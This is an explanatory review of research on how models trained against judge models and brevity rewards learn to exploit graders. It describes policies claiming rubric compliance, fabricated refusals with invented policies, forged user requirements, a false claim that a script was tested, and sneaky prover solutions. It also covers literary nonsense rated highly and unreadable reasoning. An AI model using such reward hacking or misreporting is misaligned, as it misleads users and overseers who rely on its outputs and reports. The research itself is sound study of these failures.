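A policy can also praise its own work. In the experiments with deliberate biases, the policy that earned a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. On general instructions, the policy trained with the bonus also scored lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained without it, 23.7 compared with 33.3. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model to compare answers, with 10.5 compared with 8.5.

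Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, report a case in which no one planted a bonus. They first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger one that had seen the rubric for each question. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using rubric scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge. After 600 steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for references to the rubric or claims about their own correctness, structure or length.

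One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model's answer described the stages of a derivation, stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and got full marks. Another model, which had received guidance from the larger model on its own drafts, wrote out equations and got 0.648. A student trying to follow the derivation would have learned almost nothing from the higher-scoring answer.

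The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, but told it not to give credit for claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The imitation stage may have contributed, because the larger model could see the rubric when it wrote the example answers. If some of those answers mentioned the rubric, the small model would have already learned to do the same before reinforcement learning began.

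Such claims work partly because judges give credit for content that isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly marked a rubric criterion as met. In 34.6%, the judge treated something absent or unstated as present. In another 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion. The rest were mostly loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the required point. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak judge and a strong one.

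### Refusals that come with their own approval

The fabricated refusals that Liu and colleagues found combine false context with a message to the judge. The researchers compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers then used the trained judges to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

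The non-reasoning and reasoning judges looked about equally good when tested on existing answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges of every size overoptimised. Their scores from the training judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, eventually fell. Larger training judges raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

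The researchers then read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the smaller of these two judges, and all used the same strategy. Each output refused the request, offered help with something else, and added a line marking the end of the response. It then assessed the refusal favourably and presented a policy invented to fit the request. For the essay on personal habits, the invented policy banned essays, texts of any specified length and advice about habits. The output then repeated many times that the request broke the rules.

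The reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote before giving a score of 9 closely follows the output's own assessment. It treats the invented policy as real, calls the refusal correct and reports no adversarial content. The model's instructions had told it to check for such content and to treat everything between two markers as part of the answer.

A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise judge, learned a different strategy. In the published example, the user asks for a script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script and claimed it had been tested on a Mac, although the policy could not run anything. It then added dozens of false endings, a false version of the user's request that required particular headings and a particular last word, and a second copy of the answer that included them. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, treated the added requirements as the user's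 and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

### High scores on a public benchmark

GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, was the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark above. Arena-Hard-V2 has 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing requests. The judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The standard scores include style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

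| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |

A Llama 3.1 model almost nine times the size of the small policies scored 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on hard prompts, so the small policies' scores can't reflect ordinary ability. Style control lowered the pairwise-trained policy's scores but still left it just behind o3, because style control can't remove the effect of a forged request.

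The transfer to GPT-4.1 matters because developers often check a trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 was given different prompts and graded in a different way, yet the exploit still worked. A developer choosing a writing model from this table could have picked one that refuses to write. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, because its results are easier to reproduce. The policies trained from the two Qwen models also didn't reach the same level on the benchmark.

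The policies all had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones would find the same strategies. The researchers also ran no reader study. None is needed to tell that refusing to write an essay is a failure, but the pairwise-trained policy is harder to assess because its example output contains a script underneath the clutter. The researchers didn't measure how often such answers were correct or whether people could use them.

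### Remedies that failed

The strategy seems to depend on how closely the training judge imitates the gold-standard judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the policies overoptimised in the usual way. Judges that had learned from shorter reasoning also led to lower gold-standard scores. This is probably because a judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning inherits its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool that judge can also fool gpt-oss-120b. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, similarly says that the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold-standard judge.

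Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the largest non-reasoning judge. They gave it rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised. They also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, the strongest a hundred times the weakest, and saw the same decline at all four. They didn't report either remedy for the reasoning judges, so we can infer little from these results about whether rubrics or a penalty would prevent the fabricated refusals.

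The researchers tested a third remedy directly on the refusals by giving the judge better instructions. The grading prompt already contained safeguards based on tricks from earlier trial runs. They changed its format and structure, described the new strategy in it and added rules to the system message, which the judge should treat as more authoritative than the text it grades. After several attempts, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the strategy. An added instruction had worked much better on the science answers that claimed to meet their rubrics, but those answers made only empty claims and contained no forged policy for the judge to apply.

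## Literary nonsense that models rate as good writing

Fiction is harder to judge than a refusal to write an essay, because a strange image may be a mistake or may be what the writer wanted. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published an analysis of the model's fiction. He found images that sound literary but mean nothing. In one, a narrator adjusts a microphone's pop filter as if politely counting the German language's teeth. The grammar is simple and the tone confident, but readers can't picture the comparison, because a language has no teeth and adjusting a filter doesn't resemble counting.

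Other users complained of similar sentences. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, quotes a story in which a courier "winked like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life". Delivery drivers don't do this, but the simile sounds like sharp observation.

Heilig proposed that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people can make sense of it. If judge models gave stories higher grades for far-fetched imagery during training, reinforcement learning would have made such imagery more common, as it did with headers and invented context in Su's experiment.

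### Nonsense rated out of ten

Heilig then tested the judges directly, as The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reported. He began with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He changed the wording step by step, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and other kinds of vocabulary, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

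The most extreme versions were close to pure nonsense. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The words come from opera, anatomy, computing and theology, and they don't combine into an event a reader could describe. The models rated it highly, and they consistently scored nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning turned on.

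The Star gives no scores or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. The starting text, three flat sentences about a man in the rain, has little literary merit, and a judge could reasonably give it a low mark. It would be more worrying if the models also scored nonsense above good prose by a skilled writer, because training on such scores would reward a policy for abandoning good prose.

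Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense made some evaluations more favorable and others less favorable. The weakness is therefore not limited to literature, although an author who wanted to exploit it would first have to find out which phrases help.

After Heilig published details of a similar experiment in August 2025, he saw GPT describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the chatbot to recognise them, but the phrases were public by then and could also have reached a later model through its training data. In either case, a model can learn to recognise known phrases without learning to recognise nonsense in general, and the newer models still rated nonsense highly in the 2026 tests. Anyone who repeats the experiment would need new phrases, since models may recognise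 the old ones.

### Similar weaknesses in people

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that such phrases can bypass a model's rational judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, and said that almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases.

Psychologists have found close parallels in human readers. In a 2015 paper on "pseudo-profound bullshit", Pennycook and colleagues showed students sentences that a program had assembled at random from impressive words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On average, the students rated them between somewhat and fairly profound. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the abstracts of two research papers, after adding a meaningless equation to one of them.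 The equation raised the ratings, except among people with degrees in fields such as mathematics and science. This resembles Heilig's result with arguments.

People also accept much literature that makes little literal sense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated how much sense poems made. Modern poems by people averaged 1.61 and nonsense verse by people averaged 1.71, which was not a significant difference. The readers thought nonsense verse written by AI made more sense than either. Language models learn from a lot of admired writing that is hard to follow, so they could plausibly come to treat obscurity as a sign of quality. A human reader can at least try to work out what a difficult poem means and decide whether it means anything.

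Shevlin's comparison works for a single reader and a single text, but in training, one judge may score millions of texts with the same blind spot. A panel of people has more varied weaknesses. For example, the scientists in Eriksson's study were not impressed by the equation that misled other graduates. Shevlin himself said that the effect could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation".

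### What would show that a judge caused it

In 2025, Heilig found that GPT-5 produced empty imagery, and the 2026 experiment found that GPT models rewarded nonsense. These are the two conditions for exploitation that Lyu and colleagues describe. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a judge that rewarded nonsense, we would expect the kind of prose Heilig found, but both findings could also occur without that training.

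One reason is that the writer and the judge were versions of the same model. If GPT-5 learned from its training data that dense imagery is a mark of literature, it would use that association when writing stories and when grading them. Human annotators could also be responsible, even if no judge model is involved. A person who compares two stories quickly may choose the one with the showier sentences, and a reward model trained on those choices would pass the preference on to the policy.

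Models may also exaggerate the typical features of a style. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) studied the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, whose entrants compete to write the worst opening sentence of a novel. When models, including GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, imitated the entries, they overdid the similes and metaphors. A model asked to write well might overdo them too, although a request for terrible prose invites exaggeration.

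The forum post about the courier blames temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. A high temperature could explain odd words in a story, but not why a model that reads them gives them high marks.

Another difficulty is that Heilig tested GPT-5 and its successors as judges, but any judge that scored GPT-5's stories during training must have been an earlier model or an unfinished version of GPT-5, and may have had different preferences. GPT-5.4's ratings are better evidence about the future. If OpenAI uses GPT-5 and its successors to grade later models' fiction, they could pass on their preferences, as Heilig warned.

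OpenAI's training records would show whether a judge model scored fiction and, if so, which one. The company could also compare saved versions of GPT-5 from different stages of training. If Heilig is right, empty images should be rare in the version saved before reinforcement learning and become more common as the judge's scores rise. A steady rate throughout would suggest that the images came from the original training data.

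Outside researchers could test the mechanism on an open model. They would train two copies on the same story prompts, one with a judge that rates nonsense highly and the other with a judge trained to reject it. People would then read the stories without knowing which copy wrote them. If only the first copy began to write nonsense, the judge would be the cause. This result would support Heilig's account of GPT-5 but not confirm it.

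### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

An informal experiment with jokes comes close to running half of that test. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, the user agg used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write jokes, with GPT-4.1's scores as the reward.

At first, agg asked GPT-4.1 only to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. agg then switched to a more detailed rubric that gave credit for originality. The scores rose, and Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen often added a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke involving a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

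Originality seemed to count for too much, so agg next asked GPT-4.1 for a single humour rating that took originality into account. No joke scored above 9 out of 10, and one of the two that tied for first was about a timeshare in hell. Agg was worried that GPT-4.1 rated jokes about the devil swindling people so highly, and resumed training from an earlier version of Qwen. The eventual winner starts with a cat and a laser pointer. The cat speaks and gets fired, and the joke goes on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice that form a union and a LinkedIn message sent by accident.

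Nothing in agg's prompts asked Qwen to be absurd, and we know that Qwen was trained on the judge's scores, so the experiment supports the part of Heilig's account that the GPT-5 evidence leaves open. The evidence that the jokes are bad is weaker, consisting of the opinions of agg and people who commented on the post. There was also no second run with another judge, so some of the jokes' peculiarities may come from Qwen rather than the judge. One commenter suspected that Qwen tends to write about hell and cats, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits patterns it already tends to produce.

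Commenters ran some small tests of the judges. One asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 about the winning joke, and it gave the joke 6 out of 10 but then struggled to explain what it meant. In a new conversation, the same person said that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty. This time Claude gave the joke 3 out of 10 and accurately described it as a series of random turns. When another commenter tried something similar, Claude again called the joke disjointed but still gave it 7. A judge can evidently identify a fault and take almost nothing off for it, so a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sensible score.

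Stricter instructions didn't reliably help either. One commenter told OpenAI's o4-mini that everything before the last sentence had to be pure set-up. In the resulting joke, somebody builds a laboratory to study wheat proteins and heirloom grains, then realises they were "looking for my family history in my sourdough starter". The commenter could not see what it meant. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke ever on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Google's Gemini rated it only slightly lower. These are single trials, but they suggest that replacing one company's judge with another's may not solve much of the problem.

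### Stories rated by people and by a model

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge with human readers more systematically. The study used 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 that five recent models wrote from similar prompts, 20 each. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, without being told who had written them. The people gave 441 sets of ratings.

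The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 measures. People's ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), where the AI stories also scored higher. The table gives average ratings for five of the measures.

| Measure | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
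| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge, Llama, gave every AI story full marks on six measures, including originality and creativity. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference. Llama wrote none of the stories, so the term fits only in the broad sense that it favoured text like its own.

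A judge that gives everything full marks would also be a poor guide for training. Under GRPO, the policy would learn nothing from a group of eight stories that all scored 5. If one of the eight scored 4 instead, the one-point gap would count as a large difference, and the policy's updates would depend on whatever made the judge occasionally deduct a point.

The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories against each other. Its rankings correlated with people's at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its elaboration ratings, while people's were related to their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value. Adding detail to a story would therefore probably raise the creativity score this judge gave it.

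Some of this disagreement may come from the study's design. Each story had only about two human ratings, so chance differences between raters would make even a good judge look inaccurate. The stories were available in Italian and English, and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading human plots in a model's phrasing, which could have hidden differences in style.

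The results are also evidence against the general claim that models rate nonsense highly. Llama's scores tended to fall as a story's wording became less predictable, even its scores for surprise and originality. Heilig's extreme phrases are very unpredictable, so Llama might well score them lower. Both judges could mislead a writer in training, Llama perhaps towards conventional detail and the other judge perhaps towards obscurity.

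### Which readers count

Most people in that experiment saw little difference between human and AI stories. In a larger one, readers liked the AI stories more. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Humans wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

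Time's headline, *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026), is a general claim that six stories cannot support. About 280 people read each story, enough to measure opinion of that story well. But only three were AI stories, and different stories might have produced a different result. Even if human and AI stories were equally good in general, the three AI stories would take the top three places by chance one time in 20.

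Sears and Weisberg also told participants who had written their story, sometimes falsely, and people gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that language models have the same bias, only stronger. The study used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and alternatives written by GPT-4. Some evaluators saw no label, some saw the true author and some saw the labels swapped. Labeling a passage as human-written raised the rate at which people chose it by 13.7 percentage points, and the rate at which 13 AI models chose it by 34.3 points.

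Models can therefore favour AI writing when they don't know who wrote it and mark it down when they do. The first bias is the one that matters for training, because a judge that scores a policy's drafts normally sees no author's name. Labelling the drafts as AI-generated would not fix it, because a judge that takes points off every draft still ranks them in the same order.

Expert readers have been much less favourable to AI fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten experienced writers assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. Stories by language models passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by professionals. When language models applied the same tests, none of their results correlated positively with the experts'. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco et al., 2024) compared stories by GPT-4 and the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, and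 literary critics and scholars clearly preferred Pron's.

Both experiments used models that are now old. They also compared AI writing with the work of accomplished professionals, whereas Tutone and colleagues' experiment compared it with Reddit posts. Some of the apparent gap between experts and ordinary readers may come from the stronger human writing in these two experiments.

A 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon avoids this problem because its expert and ordinary readers compared the same kinds of passages. The 159 readers chose between passages by professional writers and AI imitations of well-known authors, without knowing which was which. When the AI had only instructions and examples, the experts, who came from graduate writing programmes, strongly preferred the human passages, while the other readers were divided. A developer who checked a judge only against ordinary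 readers could therefore miss faults that are obvious to a trained writer.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI passages. They seem to have disliked the earlier passages because of ChatGPT's default style, which more training could change. That fits Heilig's view that training shaped GPT-5's prose, though it doesn't identify a judge model as the cause. None of these experiments asked readers about the empty images Heilig found, so it is still unknown how many people would notice or mind them.

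## Dense prose from training that rewards short, correct answers

A program that checks only final answers doesn't reward readable prose, so its score does nothing to counteract other pressures on the text. One is the pressure to be brief, because long outputs take more compute to generate and fill up the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, published in October 2026, that training that rewards short, correct answers has made models' writing denser. They open with a parody of the style, a sentence that "is quietly eating its own reader-patience budget". Unlike the literary nonsense in GPT-5's stories, the sentence has a clear meaning, but the reader has to work it out.

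### What makes the prose hard to read

Clark and colleagues counted six features that psychologists have linked to slower or more effortful reading. The examples come from the models' output.

| Feature | Example | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "verified red against the original" | People read unpredictable words more slowly |
| Long dependencies | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader has to remember "had" until "claims" arrives |
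| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the papercut people feel day-to-day" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Verbs made from nouns | "calendar it" | The reader may take the verb for a noun and have to start again |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | "the exact skills the worksheet hoped to teach" | Readers expect a person or animal to be doing the hoping |

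The first example comes from a coding session. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the model was reporting that its new tests had failed on the original code, as they should.

Clark and colleagues suspect a pressure towards brevity because most of these features save words. For example, "calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "this asymmetry bites" is shorter than "this asymmetry causes a problem".

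They did not test readers, so they did not measure comprehension directly. The reading difficulties in the table come from earlier experiments on other sentences, usually with one feature at a time, and some may be small in practice. Object relative clauses are easier to read when they are common and when they describe a person acting on a thing, as in "the job you hate", which one of the models wrote. People can also interpret new verbs such as "calendar". *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) suggests that readers may get used to the style, but that very dense text would still reach the limits of working memory.

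### How often models write this way

The study covered nine large models: four from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It also covered five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

Twelve of the 14 models held conversations on ten everyday topics, such as taking up the guitar at 40, with another Claude model playing the human. The nine large models also looked for and fixed bugs in public software projects in 45 coding sessions. Each of the 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, for a total of 980. Clark and colleagues analysed only the replies and essays, not the models' reasoning.

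For comparison, the researchers used film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students. All nine large models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects with animate verbs than the students did. The subtitles and Stack Exchange posts can't support the same comparison because they had already served as the standard for which word pairs were rare, and the researchers did not score them for inanimate subjects.

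The student essays are an imperfect standard. The students were in grades 6 to 12, but the prompts didn't ask the models to write like students, and a skilled adult might also use more unusual word pairs than the students did. On the other hand, the researchers left in the students' spelling mistakes, which create word pairs that appear nowhere else and would make the students' writing look more unusual than it was.

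In the chats, text from most of the large models also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that" than the film subtitles did. The researchers adjusted dependency length for sentence length, but film dialogue differs from advice about renting a home in many other ways. The subject matter alone could account for some of the stacked nouns.

To control for subject matter, Clark and colleagues had a translation model turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the original model had used it where another wording was available.

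In all three settings, the large models' text nearly always had more rare word pairs than its paraphrase. The same was largely true of noun-derived verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" or "which" were less common in the originals, so the models seem to tend to omit the optional word. Dependencies and stacked nouns mostly followed the pattern in chats and coding sessions, but not in essays.

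Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this change could happen to any text. But text from the small Llama models and the basic Olmo model changed much less under the same process, so the software alone can't explain the results for the large models.

The effects were weaker in essays than in chats and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges encourage compression, while each essay answers a single prompt. But essays also differ from chats in genre, which could also explain the weaker effects.

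### Changes between versions of a model

The role of training is easier to see in the Olmo family, whose developers released three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version was trained only to predict text, the instruct version was also trained to follow instructions, and the Think version was trained to reason before answering. The gap between original and paraphrase grew from base to instruct to Think, where it was as large as in the leading commercial models.

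Since all three versions are the same size, the difference must come from the training that followed text prediction. That training has several parts, and the comparison doesn't show which matter. The base version also wrote only essays, so chats and coding sessions provide no evidence about the whole sequence.

Newer models don't always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven density measures in three settings), and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Physics arXiv Blog takes this as a sign that readability is a training choice. The scores are consistent with that, but they can't show what Anthropic changed or whether it was trying to make the text easier to read.

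### Training with a length penalty

Clark and colleagues then tested whether a reward for brevity could change a model's grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. For example, the description might list "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the object and "the kids" as the recipients. The reward for a sentence y in response to a description x was

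R(x, y) = c(x, y) × f(y) − λ|y|.

Here c is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct. If they have 7 and 8 tokens and λ is 0.03, they get rewards of 0.79 and 0.76. A wrong sentence with 7 tokens gets −0.21. Correctness affects the reward far more than length does, but when two sentences are both correct, only length separates their rewards.

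The researchers used a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 sentences in a group are correct and half use the shorter wording. The short sentences then get a value of +0.015 and the long ones −0.015. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into +1 and −1, the same values that right and wrong answers get when a group is evenly split between them. Adding even a small length penalty to ordinary GRPO could therefore push the model strongly towards brevity on tasks it already gets right.

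Each combination of settings had three runs. Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the share of short wordings varied between 0% and 100% from run to run, so training alone changed the model's grammar but in no consistent direction. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, every run converged on the short wording. For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the share of short wordings was then above 98%.

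A KL penalty made the shift more gradual, as the mathematics predicts. If β is the strength of the penalty and the short wording is Δ tokens shorter, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of the short wording by e^(λΔ/β). The experiment used β = 0.04. For a model that originally used each wording half the time, a one-token difference would raise the short wording's share to 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, only the length of training limits the shift.

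The preference also spread to constructions that were not in the training data. The model became more likely to drop "that" from phrases like "was sure that the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so that we could follow along". The preference spread less to the four constructions without "that". Only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without a KL penalty. For one of the other three, the model already used the short form nearly every time. The model seems to have learned mainly to drop "that", and showed only weak signs of a general preference for brevity.

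The experiment shows that a length penalty can push a model towards grammar that people don't use consistently, even when no one asks for compressed language. This supports the explanation for commercial models but doesn't prove it. The trained model was small and its task artificial, and the experiment did not test whether a length penalty also leads to stacked nouns, noun-derived verbs or inanimate subjects with animate verbs, as in "the worksheet hopes". Some of these features could have other causes. For instance, a judge model that scores vivid language highly might reward "the worksheet hopes" because it reads as a metaphor.

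It is also unclear how strongly companies reward brevity. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its earlier models, which shows a commercial interest in shorter outputs. But a model can also save tokens by reasoning less or taking fewer steps, without making its sentences denser. Clark and colleagues say the ideal way to identify the cause would be to study large models during training, which they could not do at scale.

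### Solutions that people struggled to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested how training for correctness affects human readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions got longer because it started solving each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible.

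This experiment had no length penalty, yet the text became both longer and harder to read. Text can therefore become unreadable without pressure to be brief, though that pressure may explain the particular style that Clark and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a study in which 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. Each contractor had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments across the whole study. Contractors were slower on solutions from the trained model than on those from the original, and they made nearly twice as many errors.

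The drop was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where people most need to catch its mistakes. Some of the extra errors may have come from the time limit, since longer solutions leave less time for checking. The test also measured only whether people could judge a solution, which they might do without being able to learn from it.

### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by training the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model called the verifier. In the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Each round had three steps:

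1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

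The sneaky role keeps the helpful role from relying on tricks. If a confident tone alone convinced the verifier, the prover would use it in incorrect solutions too, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. In the ideal outcome, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover, and no prover of the same kind can convince it to accept an incorrect one.

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, it kept half of the improvement that training for correctness alone had produced. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracies at 60% for the more readable model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

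When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover wrote gibberish that exploited the verifier's weaknesses. One solution to a problem about a father's age contained repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations" and concluded that the father had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

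The evidence on whether people can spot the sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study with ten contractors, accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests the errors were becoming subtler. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The researchers describe the study as potentially flawed.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The translator gains reward for a convincing solution when the answer is correct and loses reward for one when the answer is wrong.

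On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model trained in a similar way to the earlier prover got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that another main reason for its low score may be that it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but no one tested them on people, so it isn't known whether they are easier to check.

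### Private reasoning and text for readers

The translator separates the working that led to the answer from the explanation shown to people. In the earlier experiment, the prover's solution served as both. Current reasoning models usually write their working first and then a separate reply. Working that is hard to read may not hurt the user, but it makes it harder to monitor how the model reached its answer.

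Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an extreme case of unreadable reasoning in the model underlying both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have different safeguards. Anthropic used other models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's training. In a few reinforcement learning tasks, when the reasoning ran long, the model began using invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis.

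A card puzzle produced the worst examples. Near the end of training, most of the long attempts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. One published excerpt joins card names, arrows and skulls with hyphens. It includes the name "THE-NEW-CANCER" for one card and ends in a long scream.

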